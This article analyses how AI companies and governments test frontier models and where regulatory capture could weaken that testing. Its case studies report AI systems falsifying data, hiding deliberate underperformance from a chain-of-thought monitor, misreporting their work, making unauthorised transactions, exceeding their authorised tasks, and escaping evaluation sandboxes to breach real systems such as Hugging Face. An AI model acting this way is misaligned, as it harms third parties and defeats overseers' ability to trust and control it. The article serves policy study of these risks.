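# Government and industry evaluation of AI models, and the risk of regulatory capture

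## What model evaluation is and what regulatory capture means

Model evaluation is the structured testing of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to find out what it can do, what it tends to do, and what people can make it do despite its safeguards. Most concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build these models run most of the tests. Government bodies run some, and so do outside organisations, usually because a company has invited or hired them.

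Regulatory capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers leads to policy that goes against the public interest. Once a government writes rules for testing AI models or starts to test them itself, AI companies have a reason to influence how it does so. If they succeed, government testing may protect the public less than people believe, and may even protect it less than testing by the companies alone did.

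### One evaluation, from question to decision

The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from the American AI company Anthropic, provides a recent example. A system card is the document in which a company reports a model's evaluations at release. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable 5.1 is for general use and has more safeguards than Mythos 5.1, which is for vetted users.

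Anthropic had to determine whether the model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known biological or chemical weapon. It calls this threshold CB-1. The company cannot let a novice try to make and use such a weapon, so it relies on proxies. One is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the Center for AI Safety. According to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks results on the test, the model receives an account of a laboratory experiment, often with an image, and must work out what went wrong or what to do next.

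Experts who took the test averaged 0.221, or about 22% correct, and Anthropic considers any model score at or above that notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two longer tasks, which involved planning the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish, it scored 0.81 and 0.87 against a threshold of 0.80. It did worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade suppliers' screening, meeting every criterion for only one pathogen in ten. Anthropic took several of the scores in this group from an earlier version without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is.

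The company concluded that the model's capabilities may cross the CB-1 threshold and chose to treat the model as though they did. That choice brings protections including classifiers that screen conversations live, controls on who gets an exemption, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The virology score probably did little to change that decision. Two earlier models had scored 0.59 and 0.55 on the same test, and Anthropic was already applying CB-1 protections to its previous models. Once new models routinely score twice the threshold, the test is unlikely to do more than confirm an earlier decision. According to a summary published by the UK AI Security Institute, France's national evaluation institute recommends that evaluators short of time and computing power first establish which decision a test is meant to inform.

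### Capability tests, safeguard tests and audits

The virology test is a capability test, which measures what a model can do without safeguards. In a safeguard test, testers try to get harmful help from the version of the model that the public will use. Anthropic ran both kinds of test for this release and reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards) in Fable 5.1. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member companies typically assess a model's capabilities first and then its mitigations.

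The two results need to be read together, because a model with expert knowledge of virology may be safe to release behind strong safeguards, and a broken safeguard matters little if the model has no dangerous knowledge. In both kinds of test, an unskilled or hurried tester will make the model look safer than it is. Other tests measure what a model tends to do unasked, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

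Unlike a model evaluation, an audit examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an assessment of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. The case for auditing is that a model can pass every test while the company protects its weights poorly or uses the model internally in ways that no release test covers. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the first level and think the top two are not yet feasible, so readers learn little from being told only that a company has been audited.

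### Five choices and three regimes

Frontier AI companies largely control what testers assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). Any arrangement for testing AI, public or private, has to make five similar choices.

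Designing a test includes setting the threshold for a notable score as well as writing the questions. Outside groups helped write the virology test, but Anthropic chose to use it and set the threshold. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the framework, which covers what counts as harm and how to score it, from authority over content, such as tasks or languages, within a framework set by others. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but there is no record that it ran the models itself.

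Developers know their own models best and may get better performance out of them in evaluations, but they have a conflict of interest when a bad result would count against their product. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) makes both points, and notes that researchers recommend third-party testing because of the conflict of interest.

Testers' access ranges from sending queries, as any customer can, to examining the model's internal workings and consulting the company's records and staff. A tester who has only the public product cannot measure what the model could do without its safeguards. Access also includes time with the model, and Kalkar and colleagues report that developers have demanded very short turnarounds.

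Publishing evaluation results lets outsiders check a company's reasoning. For example, MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls short of a higher threshold, for novel weapons, but had only the public evidence. Publishing everything would be risky, because details of a biological test or a working jailbreak would help an attacker. Canada's AI safety institute argues for disclosing a test's purpose and method but withholding such details.

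A bad evaluation result may lead to a line in a system card, stronger safeguards, a delayed release, a legal bar on release, or no action at all.

The three regimes differ in who makes these choices.

| Choice | Industry-only | Government-led | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs the test | The company, or a party it picks | Usually a public body | Public rules or testers set part; companies set the rest |
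| Who runs it | The company, or a tester it invites | Usually a public body | Companies or private evaluators, with public testers or under public rules |
| What access testers get | Whatever the company grants | Whatever the company agrees to or the law compels | Full for the company's own staff; agreed or compelled for others |
| Who sees the result | Whoever the company decides | The public body, which may publish | The company, and the public body where rules or agreements provide for it |
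| What follows a bad result | The company's own policy, which it can change | Whatever the body's powers allow, sometimes only advice | The company's response, with public powers behind it where they exist |

A company that hires an outside tester is still in the industry-only regime, because no law requires it to hire one or act on the findings. A government-led regime can also be voluntary. A public body may design and run excellent tests but still depend on a company's goodwill for access to the model. Companies also keep testing their own products after a government starts testing them, so most real arrangements with a public element are combined regimes.

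Public rules often leave testing to the company itself. Of the 136 provisions covered in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party. Some of those 30 offer a choice between the two.

### When influence becomes capture

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say regulatory capture occurs when a policy outcome is against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers through particular mechanisms, such as lobbying or control of information.

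Influence alone therefore does not amount to capture. Companies have information about their models that officials need, and Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable. For example, the public benefits if a company persuades an agency to drop a test that measures nothing useful. A bad outcome alone does not amount to capture either. If legislators underfund a testing body out of indifference, the industry may benefit without having captured anyone.

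The bad outcome of regulatory capture can lie in a policy's content, its enforcement or the structure of government. In model evaluation, a content problem would be a rule that lets each company pick its own tests and pass mark. An enforcement problem would be an agency that never acts when a favoured company fails a test. Structural problems include an agency without the funds to enforce its rules, or a weak national law that bars states from passing stronger ones.

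David Moss and Daniel Carpenter use a stricter definition of regulatory capture. They reserve the term for regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest "by the intent and action of the industry itself", as quoted in The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* One successful effort to weaken a testing rule might not meet that definition. They also insist that anyone alleging capture must first define the public interest. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, that one way to do this is to infer it from statutes. That approach is less useful for AI testing, because companies do much of the work without a statute requiring it.

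Moss and Carpenter call capture weak when regulation serves the public less well than it could but still does more good than harm, and strong when the public would be better off without the regulation. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. Evidence that companies have softened a testing rule therefore does not by itself show that the rule is worse than having none.

### Strict rules, weak rules and political control

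The best-known theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", although the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler treated regulation as a product with a market. Carrigan and Coglianese explain that firms acquire it from government to serve their private interests and create barriers against potential competitors. Firms can outbid the public because each firm has a lot at stake in a rule, while each voter has very little.

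On this account, the established companies want strict rules. A law that required every developer to run expensive human trials before release would suit a company that already ran them, and might put a rival that could not afford them out of business. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, sees the same danger across new technologies. He argues that dominant firms offer regulators their own internal procedures as "best practices", knowing that smaller competitors will struggle to follow them. He warns that regulators may mistake a company's strategy for neutral expertise, but does not conclude that they should avoid industry advice.

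Industries often fight new regulation, which an article in ProMarket (2021) calls a serious problem for Stigler's theory as an account of how regulation begins. Later accounts include the opposite kind of capture, in which companies seek weak rules, lax enforcement or no rules at all. This kind most worried the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed. Both kinds can occur in the same industry. For example, a large developer might welcome a licensing scheme that burdens its rivals and still lobby against an independent test of its own model.

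Political control is a separate problem, in which elected or appointed officials direct what a public evaluator tests, finds or publishes. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* presents capture as a delegation problem, in which a legislature gives power to an agency that has different interests and that it cannot fully monitor. With political control, any problem comes from the officials directing the agency. Dickinson cites a 1983 study by Barry Weingast and Mark Moran, who found that the US Federal Trade Commission's policies shifted with changes in the congressional committees that oversaw it.

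Such direction may be legitimate, since voters choose governments to set priorities. It may also do damage, for example if a minister suppresses an embarrassing result. If the minister did so at a company's urging, the case meets both parts of the test for capture. If the motive was electoral or ideological, the evaluator has lost its independence without any industry influence, and rules against lobbying would not have prevented that.

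### A yardstick for comparing regimes

Testing is meant to prevent harm, so the most useful measure of a testing regime is the share of serious defects that testers find before harm occurs and that someone then acts on. The regime's cost and the delays it causes count against it. A serious defect may be a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards, a safeguard that attackers can defeat, a harmful tendency, or a failure in a company's security. Acting on it means fixing it, restricting access, or postponing or cancelling the release.

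If N is the number of serious defects, F the number that testers find in time and A the number of those that someone acts on, then:

A/N = (F/N) × (A/F)

The first fraction on the right measures detection and the second measures response. A hypothetical regime where testers find 80 of 100 defects and companies act on 40 of those scores 40%. Another where testers find only 50 of 100 but companies act on 45 scores 45%, despite its weaker tests. Capture that weakens rules lowers one or both fractions. Stigler's kind may leave them unchanged, or even raise them, while adding to the cost.

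Cost here includes money and staff time, the benefits lost while a model's release is delayed, and the loss of competitors who cannot afford to comply. Good rules have these costs too. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large firms can prove that new drugs are safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market. There is no agreed way to weigh a month's delay against a defect found, so comparing a safer but slower regime with a faster one requires judgement.

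Nobody knows N, either, because some defects are never discovered. The available evidence is indirect. It consists mainly of defects that one tester found and another missed, and failures that emerged after release. This evidence is more useful for comparing two regimes than for scoring either one.

The comparison also has to be with a real alternative. Dickinson criticizes people who propose new laws for what the economist Harold Demsetz called the "Nirvana fallacy", the error of judging an imperfect present against an ideal that nobody can achieve. Anyone who compares an understaffed public tester with a company that always tests thoroughly and always acts on its findings makes the same error.

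## How AI companies evaluate their own models

Companies already test their models without a legal requirement to do so, so their current testing is the baseline for judging any public arrangement. Leading developers organise this testing around a safety framework, a published policy that links test results to safeguards and release decisions. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its own the Preparedness Framework. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It sets two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical.

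GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was the first model the company judged Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI published enough for outsiders to follow most of the evaluation process.

### GPT-6 Astra from first warning to release

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes two abilities, either of which puts a model at Critical for cybersecurity. The first is finding previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them without human help. The second is devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal. Words such as "many" leave the company room for judgement.

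On 7 August OpenAI announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It acted before it had a firm finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

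OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the test results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second set from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on the second set than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

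The company also tested Astra on real software. Its experts gave the model a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a browser, but the experts found that the build of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It developed an attack on an operating system within 12 hours.

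Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have cited this to argue for a lower level, but it chose Critical, which meant more safeguards and a later release.

OpenAI placed Astra at High for biological and chemical weapons, the level at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Astra exceeded the company's thresholds on three of four tests. One of the three uses the same SecureBio virology questions as Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's threshold on those questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and is higher than Anthropic's. Astra scored 56%, above both thresholds, but a weaker model could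 exceed Anthropic's and not OpenAI's.

On another test, about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the 80% mark, and refused to answer many of the others. OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90%. A company that wanted a reassuring result could have reported only the 63% figure.

OpenAI had more discretion over the biological tests for Critical. It retired two of its three tests and introduced three new ones, with marks based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short of the mark on all four tests in the new set. OpenAI had good reasons for the change. In one retired test, for example, interim versions of the model had inferred a hidden fact about the answers from a variable's name. But under a voluntary framework, the company doesn't need anyone's approval to replace a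 test or set a new mark.

Astra solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, a score below the company's threshold for a High rating in AI self-improvement.

### What outside evaluators added

OpenAI gave outside evaluators different kinds of access. SecureBio received a version of Astra without the usual refusals. Four private red-teaming organisations, which try to defeat safeguards, could see which layer of protection blocked each attempt. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model.

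Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, at one of Astra's higher reasoning settings, 41% of samples included a statement that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI published that conclusion along with the rates.

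The four red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own testers did find new techniques that got the model to help build cyberattacks, and the company then added mitigations. The two groups may have applied different criteria, but the internal testers also had an advantage because they could read the model's reasoning and the company's safeguard policies.

### The safeguard decision

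OpenAI's framework allows the company to release a model rated Critical if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI itself decides whether they do. It trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also uses classifiers to block dangerous answers, monitors Astra for unauthorised actions, and restricts the most advanced cyber capabilities to vetted users.

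Staff set out the case for release in an internal Safeguards Report. The report informed a recommendation from the company's Safety Advisory Group, and then leadership's decision that the safeguards were good enough. The system card contains only a public summary because the full version includes information that could help attackers, so outsiders can see the argument for release but not all the evidence.

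One published result is a reason to trust the others less. Monitors that look for bad behaviour rely partly on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such behaviour if Astra attempted it.

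Capability tests rely on the model trying, which limits what a low score can prove. Astra hid its underperformance only when instructed to, and OpenAI argues that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also discloses the decline in monitoring, listing it among the seven most important things to know about the launch.

OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it released the model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model went first to a limited group of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the card to explain more fully what its alignment tests could not establish. On 22 September it corrected health scores that a faulty test set-up had distorted. Anyone outside the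 company could spot such problems only after OpenAI had decided to release the model.

### Why companies test, and what discourages them

No law forced OpenAI to call Astra Critical, but it had several reasons to test carefully. One is that business customers will not want to give their accounts to an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that buys things without permission. In simulated workplaces, when the models were not told to ask for confirmation, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38% of the relevant cases and Astra in about 7%.

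Companies also risk lawsuits and new regulation. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and a Senate subcommittee scheduled a hearing on rogue AI agents for the end of September, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. A company may hope that being visibly careful will make legislators less eager to regulate. Its reputation matters to investors and to the researchers it wants to hire, and employees who object to a release can resign or speak out.

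These incentives are strongest when a defect hurts the company or its customers, and weaker when it hurts other people, particularly if nobody could trace the harm back to the model. A user who loses money because of an AI agent's mistake knows whom to blame, but the victims of a biological attack may never learn that a model helped the attacker.

Competition discourages AI companies from pausing work over safety concerns, because a company that pauses alone bears all the losses from the delay. In August, OpenAI announced a pause in some of its work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios noted in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that this could put the two companies on different release timelines while both were preparing to go public.

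Testing and safeguards are expensive too. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 AI chip, not counting the computing used to run the models that carried out the attacks. It also reports that monitoring Astra after release takes significant computing power. Safeguards sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity work, and customers annoyed by this can switch to a competitor.

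Finally, the company controls what it publishes. The Astra card contains plenty of unflattering material, so companies do not always hide such material, but readers cannot tell whether a published account is complete.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user.

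The new model was better in other ways. It was less likely to stop before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI plans to investigate the cause and continue refining the underlying model.

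This is good evidence that company testing can work. Internal testers found a serious defect before release, and the company dropped a planned product as a result, without needing an order from a public body.

The system may not work as well for other defects. An agent that misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interest partly matched the public's. The company was also under unusual pressure after a summer of security incidents. Jain said the model fell short of a "bar", but the published accounts do not link the decision to any of the framework's capability thresholds. OpenAI appears to have used its discretion, and it could decide differently next time.

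The public also knows much less about GPT-6.1 Astra than about the model that OpenAI released. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the Wall Street Journal's report did not identify the evaluations, as Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* pointed out. Other developers cannot check their own models for the same fault without knowing which tests revealed it.

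### Evaluations that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that developers use to share AI models. METR, an independent research organisation, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. The attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

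OpenAI did not know about the breach of Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face, which found out first, disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI established on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, added monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly.

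Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, part of the danger came from capability testing itself, because the test environment has to contain a more dangerous model than the one customers use.

Another OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health system database. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had used similar but less extensive methods on their websites. In September an agent in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and, while it investigated, suspended other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with external tools.

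In July 2026, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

Any assessment of a testing regime should include the harm that testing causes. The incidents also suggest that detection is poor, since a developer with full access to its own systems missed an attack by hundreds of its own agents for a week. The same dangerous tendencies could have emerged after release, so the incidents do not justify less testing. But the companies were exposing third parties to a risk without their consent.

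### Scoring companies from the outside

The public cannot inspect most of the tests AI companies run, so some organisations grade the companies on what they disclose. The best-known recent scorecard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute wants people to be able to compare companies' safety practices, so that the companies' reputations are at stake.

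For the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. They used public information and companies' answers to a survey. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reported that no company received an A in any area. Anthropic came first with 2.66 out of 4, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral each received an F.

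The gap between companies is larger than the change over time. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, scored seven companies from 2.64 for Anthropic to 0.37 for DeepSeek, with OpenAI at 2.10 and Google DeepMind at 1.76. The leaders have improved slightly or stayed level, while several competitors remain far behind. Judging voluntary testing only by Anthropic and OpenAI would give too favourable a view of the industry.

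Low grades do not always mean poor testing. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, so reviewers had less information about them. Fortune (2025) reported that five of the eight companies answered the survey for the December 2025 edition. Mistral objected in 2026 that the index's framework did not suit its practice of publishing models that anyone can download and modify. A company may also test well but disclose little, although the public then has no reason to trust it.

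A high grade does not guarantee safety either. The institute published its 2026 index on 7 July, with OpenAI in second place. Within a week, OpenAI's agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Reviewers who read policies and survey answers could hardly have known that the company's test environment would fail. The index measures what companies say they do across many areas, and eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

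Combining many areas into one score can also hide a change in a single important promise. Anthropic's score barely changed from 2025 to 2026, although the reviewers criticised it and other companies for weakening their commitments to pause development.

### Promises that companies can rewrite

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the new version dropped that pledge and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on documents called Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports.

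There is a serious argument for the change. If a careful company pauses while its competitors carry on, less careful companies will build the most advanced models, and the pause may not make anyone safer. The careful company also loses the revenue that pays for its safety research.

A pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. A company is most tempted to release a model with inadequate safeguards when competition is close, and Anthropic's new policy no longer requires it to pause then. Customers, investors and officials who had relied on the old pledge had no power to enforce it.

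Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). A company can therefore weaken its framework without breaking it. As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI followed its published process for Astra, but it could have changed the thresholds first.

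Joint promises, such as those companies made to the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul summit in 2024, have a similar weakness. They make companies easier to compare, and a company that withdraws may suffer some embarrassment, but they do not bind a developer that never signed. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for slower AI development, but neither can slow down a competitor that disagrees.

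## How governments evaluate AI models

A government, unlike a company, can require every developer in its territory to have its models tested. The British and American governments have largely chosen not to. Their testing bodies depend on developers agreeing to share models, and a developer can later refuse. EU law requires developers to evaluate their most powerful models and lets officials check the work. Chinese law requires companies to complete a security assessment before they offer a model to the public.

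### Testing by consent in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's technology department. The government set it up in 2023, but no statute gives it powers over developers. It relies on voluntary agreements with major AI companies for access to models before release, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

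Once a company has shared a model, AISI's staff design and run their own tests. They measure hacking skills by giving an AI agent a task, such as finding protected data, in a cyber range, which is a controlled network that imitates a real one. In some tests, staff also switch off the developer's cyber classifiers, according to Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test*.

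AISI publishes some of its findings, including in its Frontier AI Trends Report. The institute can't delay or block a release, so developers can ignore findings they disagree with. Its influence depends on the quality of its tests and on the embarrassment a company would face if it ignored a warning and harm followed.

AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

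### CAISI's agreements with five companies

The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

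CAISI's testing is also voluntary. In May 2026 the agency still lacked permanent legal standing, and bills to grant it had not passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A future administration could therefore close it without asking Congress to repeal a law.

The centre announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. Meta was not among the five companies, although Tom's Hardware wrote that every major American frontier developer now took part.

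The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. This gives CAISI an advantage over most company testers because it can compare a model's answers with classified information about weapons.

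The figure of 40 shows that companies have cooperated often, but it does not show that the tests improved anything. NIST's announcement did not name the models or give the number of defects CAISI found, so outsiders cannot estimate how well the tests detect defects or how companies respond to them.

CAISI also has two jobs that may conflict. The commerce secretary made it industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and best practice, so the same small staff must both tell companies when their models are dangerous and keep them willing to cooperate. Because CAISI depends on companies' consent, it has a reason to be tactful even if nobody lobbies it.

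### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created another voluntary arrangement, this time only for cyber capabilities. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process with four steps:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, consults other officials and determines the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
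2. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners that will get early access, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

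The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still comply. But the period comes before release to trusted partners rather than to the public, and officials may have more time while the partners use the model.

The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. If the government's testers find that a model can attack power stations, the order itself gives them no way to stop its release.

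The order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and there appear to be no later reports of its publication. CAISSI has a role in the framework (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*), but the executive order assigns the central decision to the NSA.

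The American government has reasonable grounds for keeping its benchmarks secret. If it published a cyber test, foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities it considers decisive, and developers could train their models on the questions. But the government could publish the rules of the process, such as the minimum time evaluators have access to a model and what happens after a bad result, without revealing the questions.

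Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside body to validate its work. She proposes that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, and that federally funded research centres with security clearances assess the standards. These centres don't depend on AI developers for money. Her proposal would add time and cost, but she considers this manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and defence contracts.

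Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so companies have a commercial interest in who becomes a trusted partner. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials chose a partner for its importance to infrastructure or for its connections.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways the scheme could miss dangerous models. Major developers may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short. It also warns that storing sensitive details about many models in federal systems would attract attackers. The order provides no new money for this work.

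The US administration is encouraging companies to arrange their own oversight. In early December, signatories of a White House AI accord, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies also set up their own systems or hire outside evaluators.

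### Duties on developers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes developers do most of the testing but gives officials legal powers to check it. Its duties on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will.

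Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack.

A Code of Practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

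The Code goes further than American or British practice on outside testing. Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it for each systemic risk. The Code covers four such risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It suggests that at least 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations. After release, signatories must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

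A company can skip outside testing before release if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. Both exceptions may be sensible, because retesting every small update would waste the time of scarce experts. But the company makes the first judgement about whether an exception applies, and if none does, it also picks the evaluator.

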